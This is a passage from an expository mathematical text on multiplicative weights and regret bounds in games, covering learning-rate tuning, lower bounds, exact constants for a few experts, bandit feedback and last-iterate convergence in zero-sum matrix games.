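| Guo and colleagues, exponential update | 0 to 1 | $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ | 186 |
| The same proof on a wider scale | −1 to 1 | $\sqrt{2T\ln m}$ | 372 |
| Freund and Schapire, exponential update | 0 to 1 | $\sqrt{2T\ln m}+\ln m$ | 379 |
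| Arora and colleagues, linear update | −1 to 1 | $2\sqrt{T\ln m}$ | 526 |

Freund and Schapire's 1996 analysis covers the same algorithm and gives a bound with the same scale as the top row but twice the constant, because it uses a cruder inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma. They also recommend a different rate, which in the example is $\eta\approx0.036$, half the best value above. With their rate, Hoeffding's lemma gives a bound of 235 rather than 379, so a good part of the larger bound comes from the proof rather than from how the algorithm plays.

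For the linear update, Arora and colleagues do not need Hoeffding's lemma at all. The total weight falls by the factor $1-\eta M(P_t,Q_t)$ exactly, and this is at most $e^{-\eta M(P_t,Q_t)}$. The imprecision enters in the estimate from below, since the best row's weight is now a product of linear factors. They handle it with the inequality $-\ln(1-\eta)\le\eta+\eta^2$ for $\eta\le1/2$, and obtain

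$$\sum_{t}M(P_t,Q_t)\;\le\;L_T(i)+\eta\sum_t|\ell_t(i)|+\frac{\ln m}{\eta}\qquad\text{for every row } i.$$

Replacing each $|\ell_t(i)|$ by 1 and choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\ln m/T}$ gives the bound in the last row of the table. If the losses were rescaled to an interval of width 1, this bound would be 263, still 41% above the Hoeffding bound.

### When the best strategy loses little

The cruder inequality has an advantage that the table hides. Between $\ell=0$ and $\ell=1$, the curve $e^{-\eta\ell}$ lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which is $1-(1-e^{-\eta})\ell$. Averaging over the player's mix and using $1-x\le e^{-x}$ gives

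$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\le e^{-(1-e^{-\eta})\,M(P_t,Q_t)}.$$

Together with the same estimate from below, this becomes

$$\sum_{t}M(P_t,Q_t)\;\le\;\frac{\eta L^*+\ln m}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

The number of rounds has disappeared, and the loss of the best row has taken its place. Suppose the player knows in advance some number $\Lambda$ that $L^*$ will not exceed. With $\eta=\ln\bigl(1+\sqrt{2\ln m/\Lambda}\bigr)$, as Freund and Schapire showed in their 1995 conference paper,

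$$R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{2\Lambda\ln m}+\ln m.$$

Setting $\Lambda=T$ is always safe and gives the 379 in the table. If some row loses at most 100 over the 10,000 rounds, setting $\Lambda=100$ gives a regret bound of 44 instead of 186. If some row never loses, $\Lambda$ can be 0. The rate is then infinite, so the player drops each row at its first loss and plays uniformly among the rest. The player's total loss is at most $\ln m\approx6.9$, however long the game lasts.

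In the example, this small-loss bound is tighter than the Hoeffding bound only when the best row loses less than about 2,300 in total over 10,000 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every row loses about half a point a round, so the small-loss bound is looser. The small-loss bound is useful against weak opponents, or in games with a value near 0. The bound for the linear update improves in the same way when the best row loses little.

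### When the length of the game is unknown

The best learning rate depends on $T$, and a player may not know when play will stop. The simplest remedy is the doubling trick, in which the player divides the rounds into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and restarts MWU in each block with the rate for that length. The total regret is at most the sum of the block regrets, because any single row's total loss is at least the sum of the best rows' losses in each block. The block bounds grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each time, so their sum is a geometric series. In the worst case, play stops just after a new block has begun, and the sum is $(2+\sqrt2)\approx3.41$ times the bound for known $T$. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) gives the same factor for any bound that grows with $\sqrt T$. In the example, the bound rises from 186 to 635. A player who does not know $\Lambda$ can guess a value and double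 it, starting a new block whenever the best row's loss in the current block exceeds the latest guess.

Restarting discards everything the player has learned. Lowering the rate gradually avoids this and gives a better constant. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that with $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln m/t}$ in round $t$, regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln m}$ for every $T$ at once. In the example, this bound is 263, which is $\sqrt2$ times the bound for known $T$.

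The proof changes little. Define

$$F_t(\eta)=-\frac1\eta\ln\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_i e^{-\eta L_t(i)}\Bigr),$$

a kind of soft minimum of the cumulative losses. It lies between their smallest value and their average, and it moves up towards the average as $\eta$ falls. In this notation, the Hoeffding step reads

$$M(P_t,Q_t)\;\le\;F_t(\eta_t)-F_{t-1}(\eta_t)+\frac{\eta_t}{8}.$$

Summing over the rounds produces the term $F_t(\eta_t)-F_t(\eta_{t+1})$ each time the rate drops. This term is never positive, so we can discard it, leaving $F_T(\eta_T)+\frac18\sum_t\eta_t$, where $F_T(\eta_T)$ is at most $L^*+\ln m/\eta_T$. With the rate above, $\ln m/\eta_T$ and $\frac18\sum_t\eta_t$ each contribute at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln m}$.

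The argument relies on the follow-the-regularised-leader form of the update. With a changing rate, it does not carry over to the mirror descent form.

### When the player samples its moves

So far the player's loss has been the expected loss of its mix. In actual play, the player draws one move $i_t$ from $P_t$ and suffers $\ell_t(i_t)$. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats expected loss and the loss of an individual run as equally valid targets. Going from a bound on expected loss to one on the loss of an individual run adds a term that does not depend on $m$.

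Let $D_t=\ell_t(i_t)-M(P_t,Q_t)$ be the luck in round $t$. Given everything that happened before, $D_t$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma therefore applies to it and gives $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda D_t}\le e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any $\lambda>0$. Multiplying over the rounds and using Markov's inequality,

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sum_t D_t\ge a\Bigr)\;\le\;e^{-\lambda a+\lambda^2T/8},$$

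which equals $e^{-2a^2/T}$ at the best choice, $\lambda=4a/T$. So with probability at least $1-p$, the realised regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln m}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(1/p)}{2}}.$$

In the example with $p=0.01$, the additional term is about 152, so with probability at least 0.99 the realised regret is below about 338, or 0.034 per round. The two terms would be equal at $p=1/1{,}000$, where $1/p=m$, because $m$ and $1/p$ enter the formula in the same way.

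The opponent may react to every earlier draw but must commit to $Q_t$ before seeing $i_t$. If the opponent saw $i_t$ first, $D_t$ would no longer have mean zero, and in rock-paper-scissors the player could lose every round. When a program runs both sides and computes expected losses exactly, nothing is random, so the additional term disappears.

### A limit that applies to every algorithm

No rule can do much better than $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ against an arbitrary opponent. Suppose an independent fair coin flip sets each row's loss in each round to 0 or 1. Past losses then give no information about future ones, so every algorithm loses $T/2$ on average. Each row also loses $T/2$ on average, but regret compares the player with the row that happened to lose least. Seldin likens that row to a competitor who gets $m$ tries at the coin-flipping and keeps the best one, while the algorithm gets a single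 try.

A row's total loss is close to a normal variable with standard deviation $\sqrt T/2$. The smallest of $m$ such totals lies about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations below the mean when $m$ is large, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\sqrt{2\ln m}=\sqrt{\frac{T\ln m}{2}}.$$

This lower bound has the same leading constant as the upper bound. At least one loss sequence must produce regret no smaller than the average over random sequences, so no algorithm can guarantee less than that average. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1997 that MWU attains this value and that the constant is optimal as both $m$ and $T$ grow.

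For finite $m$, the upper and lower bounds do not quite match. The expected maximum of 1,000 independent standard normal variables is 3.24, which is less than $\sqrt{2\ln 1000}\approx3.72$. With 10,000 rounds the standard deviation is 50, so no algorithm can guarantee regret below about 162, while MWU guarantees 186. Another algorithm could therefore improve on MWU's guarantee by at most 13%.

The coin-flipping opponent needs a game matrix with a column for every pattern of 0s and 1s. An algorithm may do better in a game with fewer columns, and lower bounds for two copies of MWU playing each other need a separate argument.

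Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, showed that MWU itself does not always do better than its bound. For every even number of strategies $m$, the worst-case regret of optimally tuned MWU is asymptotically equal to $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ as $T$ grows. Their opponent is deterministic. For most of the game, it divides the rows into two equal halves and makes the halves lose in alternate rounds. For the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds, it picks one row and makes all the others lose.

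Each pair of alternating rounds adds about $\eta/4$ to the player's regret, because the player has just moved weight towards the half that is about to lose. This adds up to $\eta T/8$ over nearly $T/2$ pairs. In the final stretch the player takes time to find the one good row, which adds $(\ln m)/\eta$. The opponent thus makes the player incur both terms of the upper bound in the same game. With a thousand rows and 10,000 rounds, alternating for 9,700 rounds and then favouring one row for 300 gives a regret of about 184, compared with the bound of 186.

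For odd $m$, Gravin and colleagues prove a lower bound that is smaller by the factor $\sqrt{1-1/m^2}$. Lowering the rate over time does not help MWU against this opponent. Gravin and colleagues also show that MWU's worst-case regret is at least two thirds of $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ however the player varies the rate, even at random.

### Exact constants for a few strategies

When the player has only a few strategies, some rules have lower worst-case regret than MWU. Suppose there are two rows, and each round the opponent flips a coin to decide which row loses 1 and which loses 0. The player loses $T/2$ on average. The gap between the two rows' totals is a random walk with steps of $\pm1$, and after $T$ steps its average distance from zero is about $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$. The better row's total is half that distance below $T/2$, so regret is at least $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}\approx0.399\sqrt T$. Thomas Cover solved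 this case exactly in the 1960s, and a player can hold its regret to this value, while MWU's worst case is $0.589\sqrt T$.

Exact solutions for more strategies took about fifty years, according to the history in Calder and Drenska's *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (2026). Gravin, Peres and Sivan solved the game for three strategies, in a variant that ends with a small fixed probability after each round. Their optimal opponent ranks the strategies by their results so far, then flips a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones do well next. They conjectured that this pattern, called COMB, is optimal for any number of strategies. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang confirmed it for four. For five, Calder and Drenska proved that the opponent should group the first and third ranks against the other three, and that COMB matches this only where the top two strategies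 are tied and so are the next two.

They then carried the solution over to games of known length. The smallest possible regret for five strategies is $\frac{45\pi^{3/2}}{256\sqrt2}\sqrt T\approx0.692\sqrt T$, as Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, proved. The values for long games are:

| Strategies | Smallest possible regret | MWU's guarantee | Excess of MWU's guarantee |
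|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.399\sqrt T$ | $0.589\sqrt T$ | 48% |
| 3 | $0.532\sqrt T$ | $0.741\sqrt T$ | 39% |
| 4 | $0.627\sqrt T$ | $0.833\sqrt T$ | 33% |
| 5 | $0.692\sqrt T$ | $0.897\sqrt T$ | 30% |

With two or four strategies, MWU's worst-case regret equals its regret bound. With three or five, it could be lower than the bound, by at most 6% and 2% respectively. The optimal rules are much harder to use than MWU because the player's probabilities are the derivatives of the solution of a partial differential equation. For five strategies, the formula for that solution is an infinite series.

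No exact value is known for six or more strategies. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that in these cases no fixed pattern of ranks is optimal for the opponent throughout the game, which rules out the kind of solution that worked for smaller numbers. It also gives a short derivation of the large-$m$ limit $\sqrt{\ln m/2}$, so the percentages in the table approach zero as $m$ grows.

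All of these constants assume that the player knows $T$. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, found the best possible guarantee for two strategies when the player does not know $T$. The regret is at most $\gamma\sqrt t/2$ at every time $t$, where $\gamma\approx1.307$ is a constant from the theory of Brownian motion. This bound is about $0.653\sqrt t$, 64% more than when $T$ is known. The relative increase disappears in the limit of many strategies. Calder and Drenska report a 2026 algorithm by Cai and colleagues that does not need to know $T$ and whose regret at every time $t$ is at most $\sqrt{t\ln m/2}$, up to a factor that tends to 1 as $m$ grows.

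## How the guarantee depends on the number of strategies and on feedback

MWU's regret bound, $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$, grows slowly with the number of strategies $m$. Going from a thousand strategies to a million doubles $\ln m$, which raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With a thousand strategies, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after about 34,500 rounds, and each tenfold increase in $m$ adds about 11,500 rounds. A game with $10^{100}$ strategies would need about 1.15 million rounds.

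The bound does leave out the opponent's number of strategies, $n$. The opponent may have three columns or infinitely many, because the proof uses only the losses that the opponent's choices produce. (In self-play both numbers matter, since the column player's regret depends on $\ln n$, and lower bounds for self-play involve both logarithms.)

The logarithm enters the proof through the starting weights. The best row begins with a share $1/m$ of the total weight. If it never loses and every other row loses 1 in each round, the others' combined weight must shrink by a factor of about $m$ before the best row reaches a probability of one half. This takes $\ln m/\eta$ rounds. With $\eta=0.074$, that is 93 rounds for a thousand rows and 187 for a million, and in most of those rounds the player's loss is close to 1.

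No algorithm can remove the logarithm for arbitrary losses, because against the coin-flipping opponent each extra row is another chance for some row to do well by luck. When rows are related, however, the bound can be loose. If a game lists Rock, Paper and Scissors a thousand times each, the copies always have equal weights, so MWU plays exactly as it would with three rows, yet the bound contains $\ln 3000\approx8.0$ instead of $\ln3\approx1.1$. The bound is larger than necessary because the proof counts the final weight of only one of the thousand best rows.

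### Bounds that leave out the number of strategies

A more careful estimate of the final weight avoids this waste. Let the player start from any distribution $\pi$ over the rows, so that $w_1(i)=\pi(i)$ and the total weight is 1. For any mixed strategy $P$, the concavity of the logarithm gives

$$\ln W_{T+1}=\ln\sum_i P(i)\,\frac{\pi(i)\,e^{-\eta L_T(i)}}{P(i)}\;\ge\;-\eta\sum_i P(i)L_T(i)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi).$$

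The estimate from above is the same as before, except that it starts from $\ln W_1=0$. Together they give

$$\sum_{t=1}^T M(P_t,Q_t)-\sum_i P(i)L_T(i)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left side is the player's regret against $P$. If $P$ is a single row $i$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/\pi(i))$, which is again $\ln m$ when the starting weights are equal.

Suppose a player with a million rows expects one of them to do well, gives it a starting weight of 1/2 and splits the other half evenly among the rest. In the regret bound, the $\ln m\approx13.8$ of a uniform start becomes $\ln2\approx0.7$ against the favoured row and rises only to 14.5 against any other. But the guarantee against the other rows weakens much more if the player tunes the learning rate for the favoured row. Over 10,000 rounds, that rate guarantees a regret of at most 59 against the favoured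 row and about 645 against any other, compared with 263 for a uniform start at its own best rate. The list of rows can even be infinite if row $i$ gets the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, since these weights add up to 1. With $m$ rows, however, at least one starting weight is $1/m$ or less, so no choice of starting weights $\pi$ improves on the uniform start's guarantee against every row.

With a uniform start, the player can also aim to match a row near the top instead of the best one. If the rows are ranked by total loss, the uniform mix $P$ of the best fraction $q$ has KL divergence at most $\ln(1/q)$ from the uniform distribution, and its loss is no higher than that of the worst row in the group. The player's regret against that row is therefore at most $\sqrt{T\ln(1/q)/2}$ at the best learning rate. For the top 1% over 10,000 rounds this is 152, however many rows there are. With a million rows,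 though, this only guarantees that the player nearly matches the 10,000th best. If a single row does far better than all the others, the bound does not ensure that the player comes close to it.

The best $\eta$ for this purpose depends on $q$. Luo and Schapire, in *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting*, removed the need to choose it. They treat each row as a chip on a line whose position $s$ is the row's total loss minus the player's, so chips far to the left are rows that have lost much less than the player. The player picks its probabilities so that the average of a potential function, which is high on the left, never increases. An exponential potential yields MWU, with a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln(1/q)}$. This is twice the value above because their proof lets chips move by any amount between −1 and 1 in each round. A potential that grows like $e^{s^2/T}$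 on the left and stays flat on the right yields a rule they call NormalHedge.DT. In this potential $q$ is only a constant multiplier, which cancels when the player normalises the weights. The rule therefore has a similar guarantee for all fractions and all game lengths at once, and it works with infinitely many strategies.

Restricting the comparison also leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, call a distribution over $m$ strategies $\sigma$-smooth if no strategy has a probability above $1/(\sigma m)$. In a $\sigma$-smooth equilibrium, no player gains by switching to a $\sigma$-smooth distribution. At $\sigma=1/m$ this is an ordinary equilibrium, and at $\sigma=1$ players can switch only to the uniform distribution. If $P$ is $\sigma$-smooth, each $P(i)$ is at most $1/\sigma$ times the uniform probability, so the KL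 divergence of $P$ from uniform is at most $\ln(1/\sigma)$. MWU's regret against every $\sigma$-smooth strategy is therefore at most $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\sigma)/2}$, which does not depend on $m$.

The drawback is that the row player is exposed to opponents who concentrate their play on a few columns. Suppose the row player's strategy loses 1 to one of the opponent's thousand columns and nothing to the others. With $\sigma=0.1$, a smooth opponent can put at most 1% on the winning column, so it gains at most 0.01 per round on average. An unrestricted opponent can play that column every round and gain 1 each time.

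The restriction does no harm in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers. One player spreads weight over the training examples and the other picks classifiers. To get the error down to 1% of the examples, the second player only needs to guard against weightings spread over at least 1% of them. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this is why the number of boosting rounds need not depend on the number of examples.

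### Many strategies in each round

The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies, but each round updates the weight of every strategy. To guarantee an average regret of 0.01, a player with a thousand strategies makes about 35 million weight updates, and a player with a million makes about 69 billion. The second player needs twice as many rounds but makes two thousand times as many updates, and must also compute the losses. Double oracle methods reduce the work by playing only strategies they have already found, and one of them, Online Double Oracle, has a regret bound that depends on the number of those strategies.

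Sequential games such as poker have too many pure strategies to store a weight for each. A pure strategy in these games specifies an action at every decision point the player might reach. If the player can receive any of 100 hands and must bet or fold with each, there are $2^{100}\approx1.3\times10^{30}$ pure strategies. The natural logarithm of that number is only 69, which gives a regret bound of about 0.06 per round over 10,000 rounds.

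Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, showed how to run exactly the same MWU without listing the plans. The method relies on the fact that a plan's loss is a sum of losses from the separate actions it contains. An exponential turns sums into products, so the weight of a plan is the product of one factor per action:

$$w(\text{plan})=\prod_{k\in\text{plan}}b(k),\qquad b(k)=e^{-\eta\,(\text{cumulative loss of action }k)}.$$

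The player therefore stores one number per action. It still has to add up the weights of all the plans, and the game tree makes this cheap. Let $K_j$ be the total weight of all the ways of playing on from decision point $j$. Then

$$K_j=\sum_a b(j,a)\prod_{j'}K_{j'},$$

where $j'$ runs over the decision points that can come next after action $a$. Starting from the end of the game and working backwards, the player visits each action once. The probability of action $a$ at point $j$ is its term in the sum divided by $K_j$.

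Suppose a player may check, which ends the hand, or bet, after which it may have to call or fold. The current factors are 0.8 for checking, 0.5 for betting, 0.9 for calling and 0.7 for folding. The total weight at the second decision is $0.9+0.7=1.6$, so betting has weight $0.5\cdot1.6=0.8$, and the player bets with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.8)=0.5$. Listing the three plans, which have weights 0.8, 0.45 and 0.35, gives the same probability. In the 100-hand game, the total weight is the product of the 100 separate sums, so 100 additions replace a sum over $10^{30}$ plans.

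Farina and colleagues prove that each round takes time proportional to the number of actions in the player's decision tree. The number of plans is at most $A^{S}$, where $A$ is the largest number of choices at any point and $S$ is the largest number of actions a single plan can contain, so regret is at most of order $\sqrt{S\,T\ln A}$. Running MWU separately at each decision point gives a bound of order $S\sqrt{T\ln A}$, which is ten times as large when $S=100$. The same method works for other structured choices, such as paths through a network or sets of a fixed size, as long as losses add up over the parts and the sum of products is easy to compute. There is no such shortcut for an arbitrary matrix.

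Researchers also use no-regret self-play to align large language models (Ito, Luo and colleagues, *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, 2025). Every possible response is a pure strategy there. There are too many responses to store a weight for each, so developers train a neural network to approximate the update, and the regret bound for exact MWU does not automatically apply to the approximation.

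### Seeing only one's own loss

Under bandit feedback the player sees only the loss of its own move, so step 4 of MWU lacks most of its input. The Exp3 algorithm fills the gap with estimates. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, state it for payoffs $x_t(i)$ between 0 and 1, which the player wants to be high:

1. Compute the MWU probabilities from the weights and mix in a little uniform play: $P_t(i)=(1-\gamma)\,w_t(i)/W_t+\gamma/m$.
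2. Draw a move $i_t$ from $P_t$ and observe its payoff.
3. Set the estimate $\hat x_t(i_t)=x_t(i_t)/P_t(i_t)$ for that move and $\hat x_t(i)=0$ for all the others.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{\gamma\hat x_t(i)/m}$.

Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average. If Scissors has a payoff of 1 and the player uses it a tenth of the time, the estimate is 10 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest. The uniform play ensures that the player keeps trying every move. Without it, the player might abandon a move that did badly early on and never find out that it has improved.

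The estimates are right on average but noisy, and the noise explains the larger regret. In the proof of the bound for MWU, the price of each update depends on the average squared loss under the player's own mix, which never exceeds 1 when the player sees every loss. With the estimates, the expected value of the same quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i P_t(i)\,\hat x_t(i)^2=\sum_i P_t(i)\cdot P_t(i)\,\frac{x_t(i)^2}{P_t(i)^2}=\sum_i x_t(i)^2\;\le\;m.$$

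The term proportional to $\eta T$ in the regret bound thus becomes proportional to $\eta mT$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance this term against $\ln m/\eta$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{Tm\ln m}$. Auer and colleagues prove a bound of $2.63\sqrt{Tm\ln m}$ when the player knows $T$.

With a thousand strategies, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes 345 rounds of MWU with full information and about 4.8 million rounds of Exp3. Going from a thousand strategies to a million doubles the number of rounds for MWU and multiplies it by 2,000 for Exp3.

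No algorithm can avoid an increase in regret of this kind. Auer and colleagues consider a game in which $m-1$ strategies have a payoff of 0 or 1 with equal probability and one strategy is slightly better. A player has to try each strategy many times to find the better one, because each trial gives information only about the strategy tried. For any algorithm, some choice of payoffs leads to a regret of at least $\frac1{20}\sqrt{mT}$ (or $\frac1{20}T$ in games shorter than $m$ rounds). This rules out any bound that, like MWU's, grows only with a power of $\ln m$.

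Exp3's regret bound has a factor of $\sqrt{\ln m}$ that the lower bound lacks, and here that factor can be removed. Ito and colleagues use an algorithm named Tsallis-INF, which replaces the entropy penalty of MWU with $-2\sum_i\sqrt{P(i)}$ and has regret of order $\sqrt{mT}$ against any opponent.

Exp3's guarantee holds for expected regret, and a single run can have much larger regret. The variance of an estimate can be close to $1/P_t(i)$, so the regret of a single run might be as large as $T^{3/4}$. Auer and colleagues' variant, Exp3.P, corrects this by adding a bonus to the estimates of rarely played moves. In a repeated matrix game, a player who knows only its own number of strategies and the range of the payoffs can use such methods to approach the value of the game, however many strategies the opponent has.

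### Bandit feedback in matrix games

When two players both use bandit algorithms, the exploitability of their average strategies is the sum of their average regrets. With Exp3, this sum shrinks as $\sqrt{(m+n)/T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and Ito and colleagues note that no algorithm improves on this in the worst case. They show that Tsallis-INF does better in easier games. If both players run it, each player's regret is at most of order $c_1\log T+\sqrt{c_2T}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the game. The constant $c_2$ is small when the equilibrium uses few strategies and zero when the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

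Much of the work since 2025 concerns the players' current strategies, which matter when players learn and compete at the same time. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, and Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, compare the known rates. For games with $m$ strategies per player, and apart from further logarithmic factors, they come to this:

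| What a player sees after each round | Strategies measured | Exploitability after $t$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of every strategy (plain MWU) | Average | $\sqrt{\ln m/t}$ |
| Its own loss | Average | $\sqrt{m/t}$ |
| Its own loss | Current, in expectation | $t^{-1/3}$, times a factor depending on $m$ |
| Its own loss | Current, with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$, times a factor depending on $m$ |
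| Its own loss and the opponent's move | Current, with high probability | $\sqrt{m/t}$ |

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, explain the slow rates with a game of two strategies each, in which the entries are the row player's chances of losing 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The number $\varepsilon$ is small, and the players do not know it. The column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each column half the time, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The row player's equilibrium strategy is to play Row 1 with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, so the row player has to learn $\varepsilon$. But if the column player plays half and half, both rows lose exactly 1/2, so the losses contain no information about $\varepsilon$. If the column player plays Column 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$,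 the expected loss of Row 1 becomes $1/2+\delta/3-2\delta\varepsilon$. Only the last term depends on $\varepsilon$, and detecting a difference of that size takes about $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. A column player who must stay within about $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium has $\delta\approx\varepsilon$, so the row player needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. After $t$ rounds, the row player can therefore reduce its exploitability to about $t^{-1/4}$. If the column player could keep $\delta$ large, $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds would be enough, which gives the usual rate of $t^{-1/2}$. A rate of $t^{-1/3}$ is possible when the guarantee only has to hold in expectation, because players can then make rare but large deviations.

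Of the methods in *The Harder Path* that reach these rates, one needs randomness that both players share, and the other needs to know roughly how long play will last. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its players use mirror descent with the penalty $-\sum_i\ln P(i)$, which goes to infinity as any probability approaches zero. This limits the noise in the estimates, and with high probability exploitability stays below a bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ in every round. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the rate to general convex sets of strategies.

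If the row player sees the opponent's move in the two-by-two game, it can record its losses against each column separately and estimate $\varepsilon$ directly, even when the opponent plays half and half. It is reasonable to assume the move is visible when one program records both sides of self-play, or when a person compares two responses that the program selected. Hait and colleagues used this information to reach a rate of $m^2/\sqrt t$ by periodically solving an estimated version of the game.

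Zhang improved this to $\sqrt{m/t}$, which matches a known lower bound, with a modified form of MWU. The method builds on an idea from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), in which each player runs a learning algorithm internally and plays the running average of that algorithm's strategies. The observed losses come from play between the averages, but the internal learners need losses against each other. Zhang corrects for this by reweighting the observations and adding a factor to each exponential update that lowers the weight of moves the internal learner uses much more often than the player does. Each phase of play starts from the strategies the previous phase produced, so the analysis includes a term for unequal starting weights, the logarithm of one over the smallest starting probability. Each round takes a number of operations proportional to $m$.

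Other work bounds Nash regret, the player's total shortfall from the value of the game. A player who knows the matrix can keep it at zero or below by playing a minmax strategy, so it measures only the loss from not knowing the matrix. In *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), Zhang gives an algorithm whose expected Nash regret is at most a game-dependent constant times $\log^2T$ against any opponent whose moves the player can see. If the player cannot see them, some games with two strategies per player force a Nash regret of order $\sqrt T$. A player can have low Nash regret without exploiting a weak opponent's mistakes. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who mixes uniformly against an opponent who always plays Rock has no Nash regret, but its ordinary regret grows by half a point every round.

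## What low regret gives in a zero-sum game

Regret compares a player's payoff only with what its own fixed strategies would have earned. In a zero-sum game, low regret also limits what any opponent can win, and if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

### One MWU player against any opponent

Let $\bar Q$ be the mean of the opponent's mixed strategies over $T$ rounds. The best fixed row would have lost $T\min_i M(i,\bar Q)$ in total, so rearranging the definition of regret gives

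$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(P_t,Q_t)\;=\;v+\frac{R_T}{T}-\Bigl(v-\min_i M(i,\bar Q)\Bigr).$$

The term in brackets measures how beatable the opponent's average play was. It is never negative, because the row player can reply to any column mix with a loss of at most $v$. It is zero exactly when $\bar Q$ is optimal for the column player, meaning it guarantees a gain of at least $v$. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses this identity to study opponents who try to exploit a learner.

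Dropping the bracket leaves the guarantee from the first section, an average loss of at most $v+R_T/T$ against any opponent.

Against a weaker opponent, MWU's average loss can fall below the value of the game. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each. Paper loses an average of 0.375 a round against this mix, which is 0.125 below the game's value of 0.5. MWU's average regret bound with three strategies, $\sqrt{\ln 3/(2T)}$, is less than 0.125 when $T \geq 36$, so from then on its average loss is guaranteed to be below the value. Over 10,000 rounds, MWU loses at most about 0.382 a round on average, while the equilibrium strategy loses 0.5.

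### An opponent who best-responds in every round

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis illustrate exploitation with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper uses MWU to choose between diving left and right, and the kicker knows the rule. Suppose the keeper loses 1 when it dives the wrong way and 0 otherwise, so the value of the game is 1/2, and let $\eta=0.1$. The keeper starts with equal probabilities, the kicker shoots left, and the keeper's expected loss is 0.5. The keeper then dives left with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1})\approx0.525$, and the kicker shoots right and scores with that probability. Left and right now have the same cumulative loss, so the keeper returns to equal probabilities and the cycle repeats.

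The kicker gains 0.025 above the game's value every two rounds. For a general learning rate $\eta$, the total gain over $T$ rounds is $\frac T4\tanh(\eta/2)$, or about $\eta T/8$ when $\eta$ is small. Always diving to the same side loses exactly half the time against this kicker, so the keeper's regret equals the kicker's total gain. With the rate that minimises the regret bound for 10,000 rounds, $\eta\approx0.024$, the regret is 29, compared with a bound of 59.

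A smaller $\eta$ would lower this figure but raise the regret in a game where one of two rows always loses 1 and the other never loses. Over a long game, that regret is about $\ln 2/\eta$. For any $\eta$, the larger of $\eta T/8$ and $\ln 2/\eta$ is at least $\sqrt{T\ln2/8}\approx0.29\sqrt T$. So a player who must fix $\eta$ without knowing the game faces regret of order $\sqrt T$ in one of these two games, even though the opponent always best-responds.

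Guo and colleagues proved that the cycling in the penalty game is typical of a large class of games. They assume that all losses are rational numbers, that the game has a unique equilibrium in which both players use every strategy, that the matrix satisfies a non-degeneracy condition, and that $\eta$ is small. Under these conditions, both players' strategies become periodic after finitely many rounds.

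The proof follows the KL divergence from the row player's equilibrium strategy $P^*$ to its current strategy $P_t$. By Hoeffding's lemma,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P_t)\;\le\;\eta\bigl(v-M(P_t,Q_t)\bigr)+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

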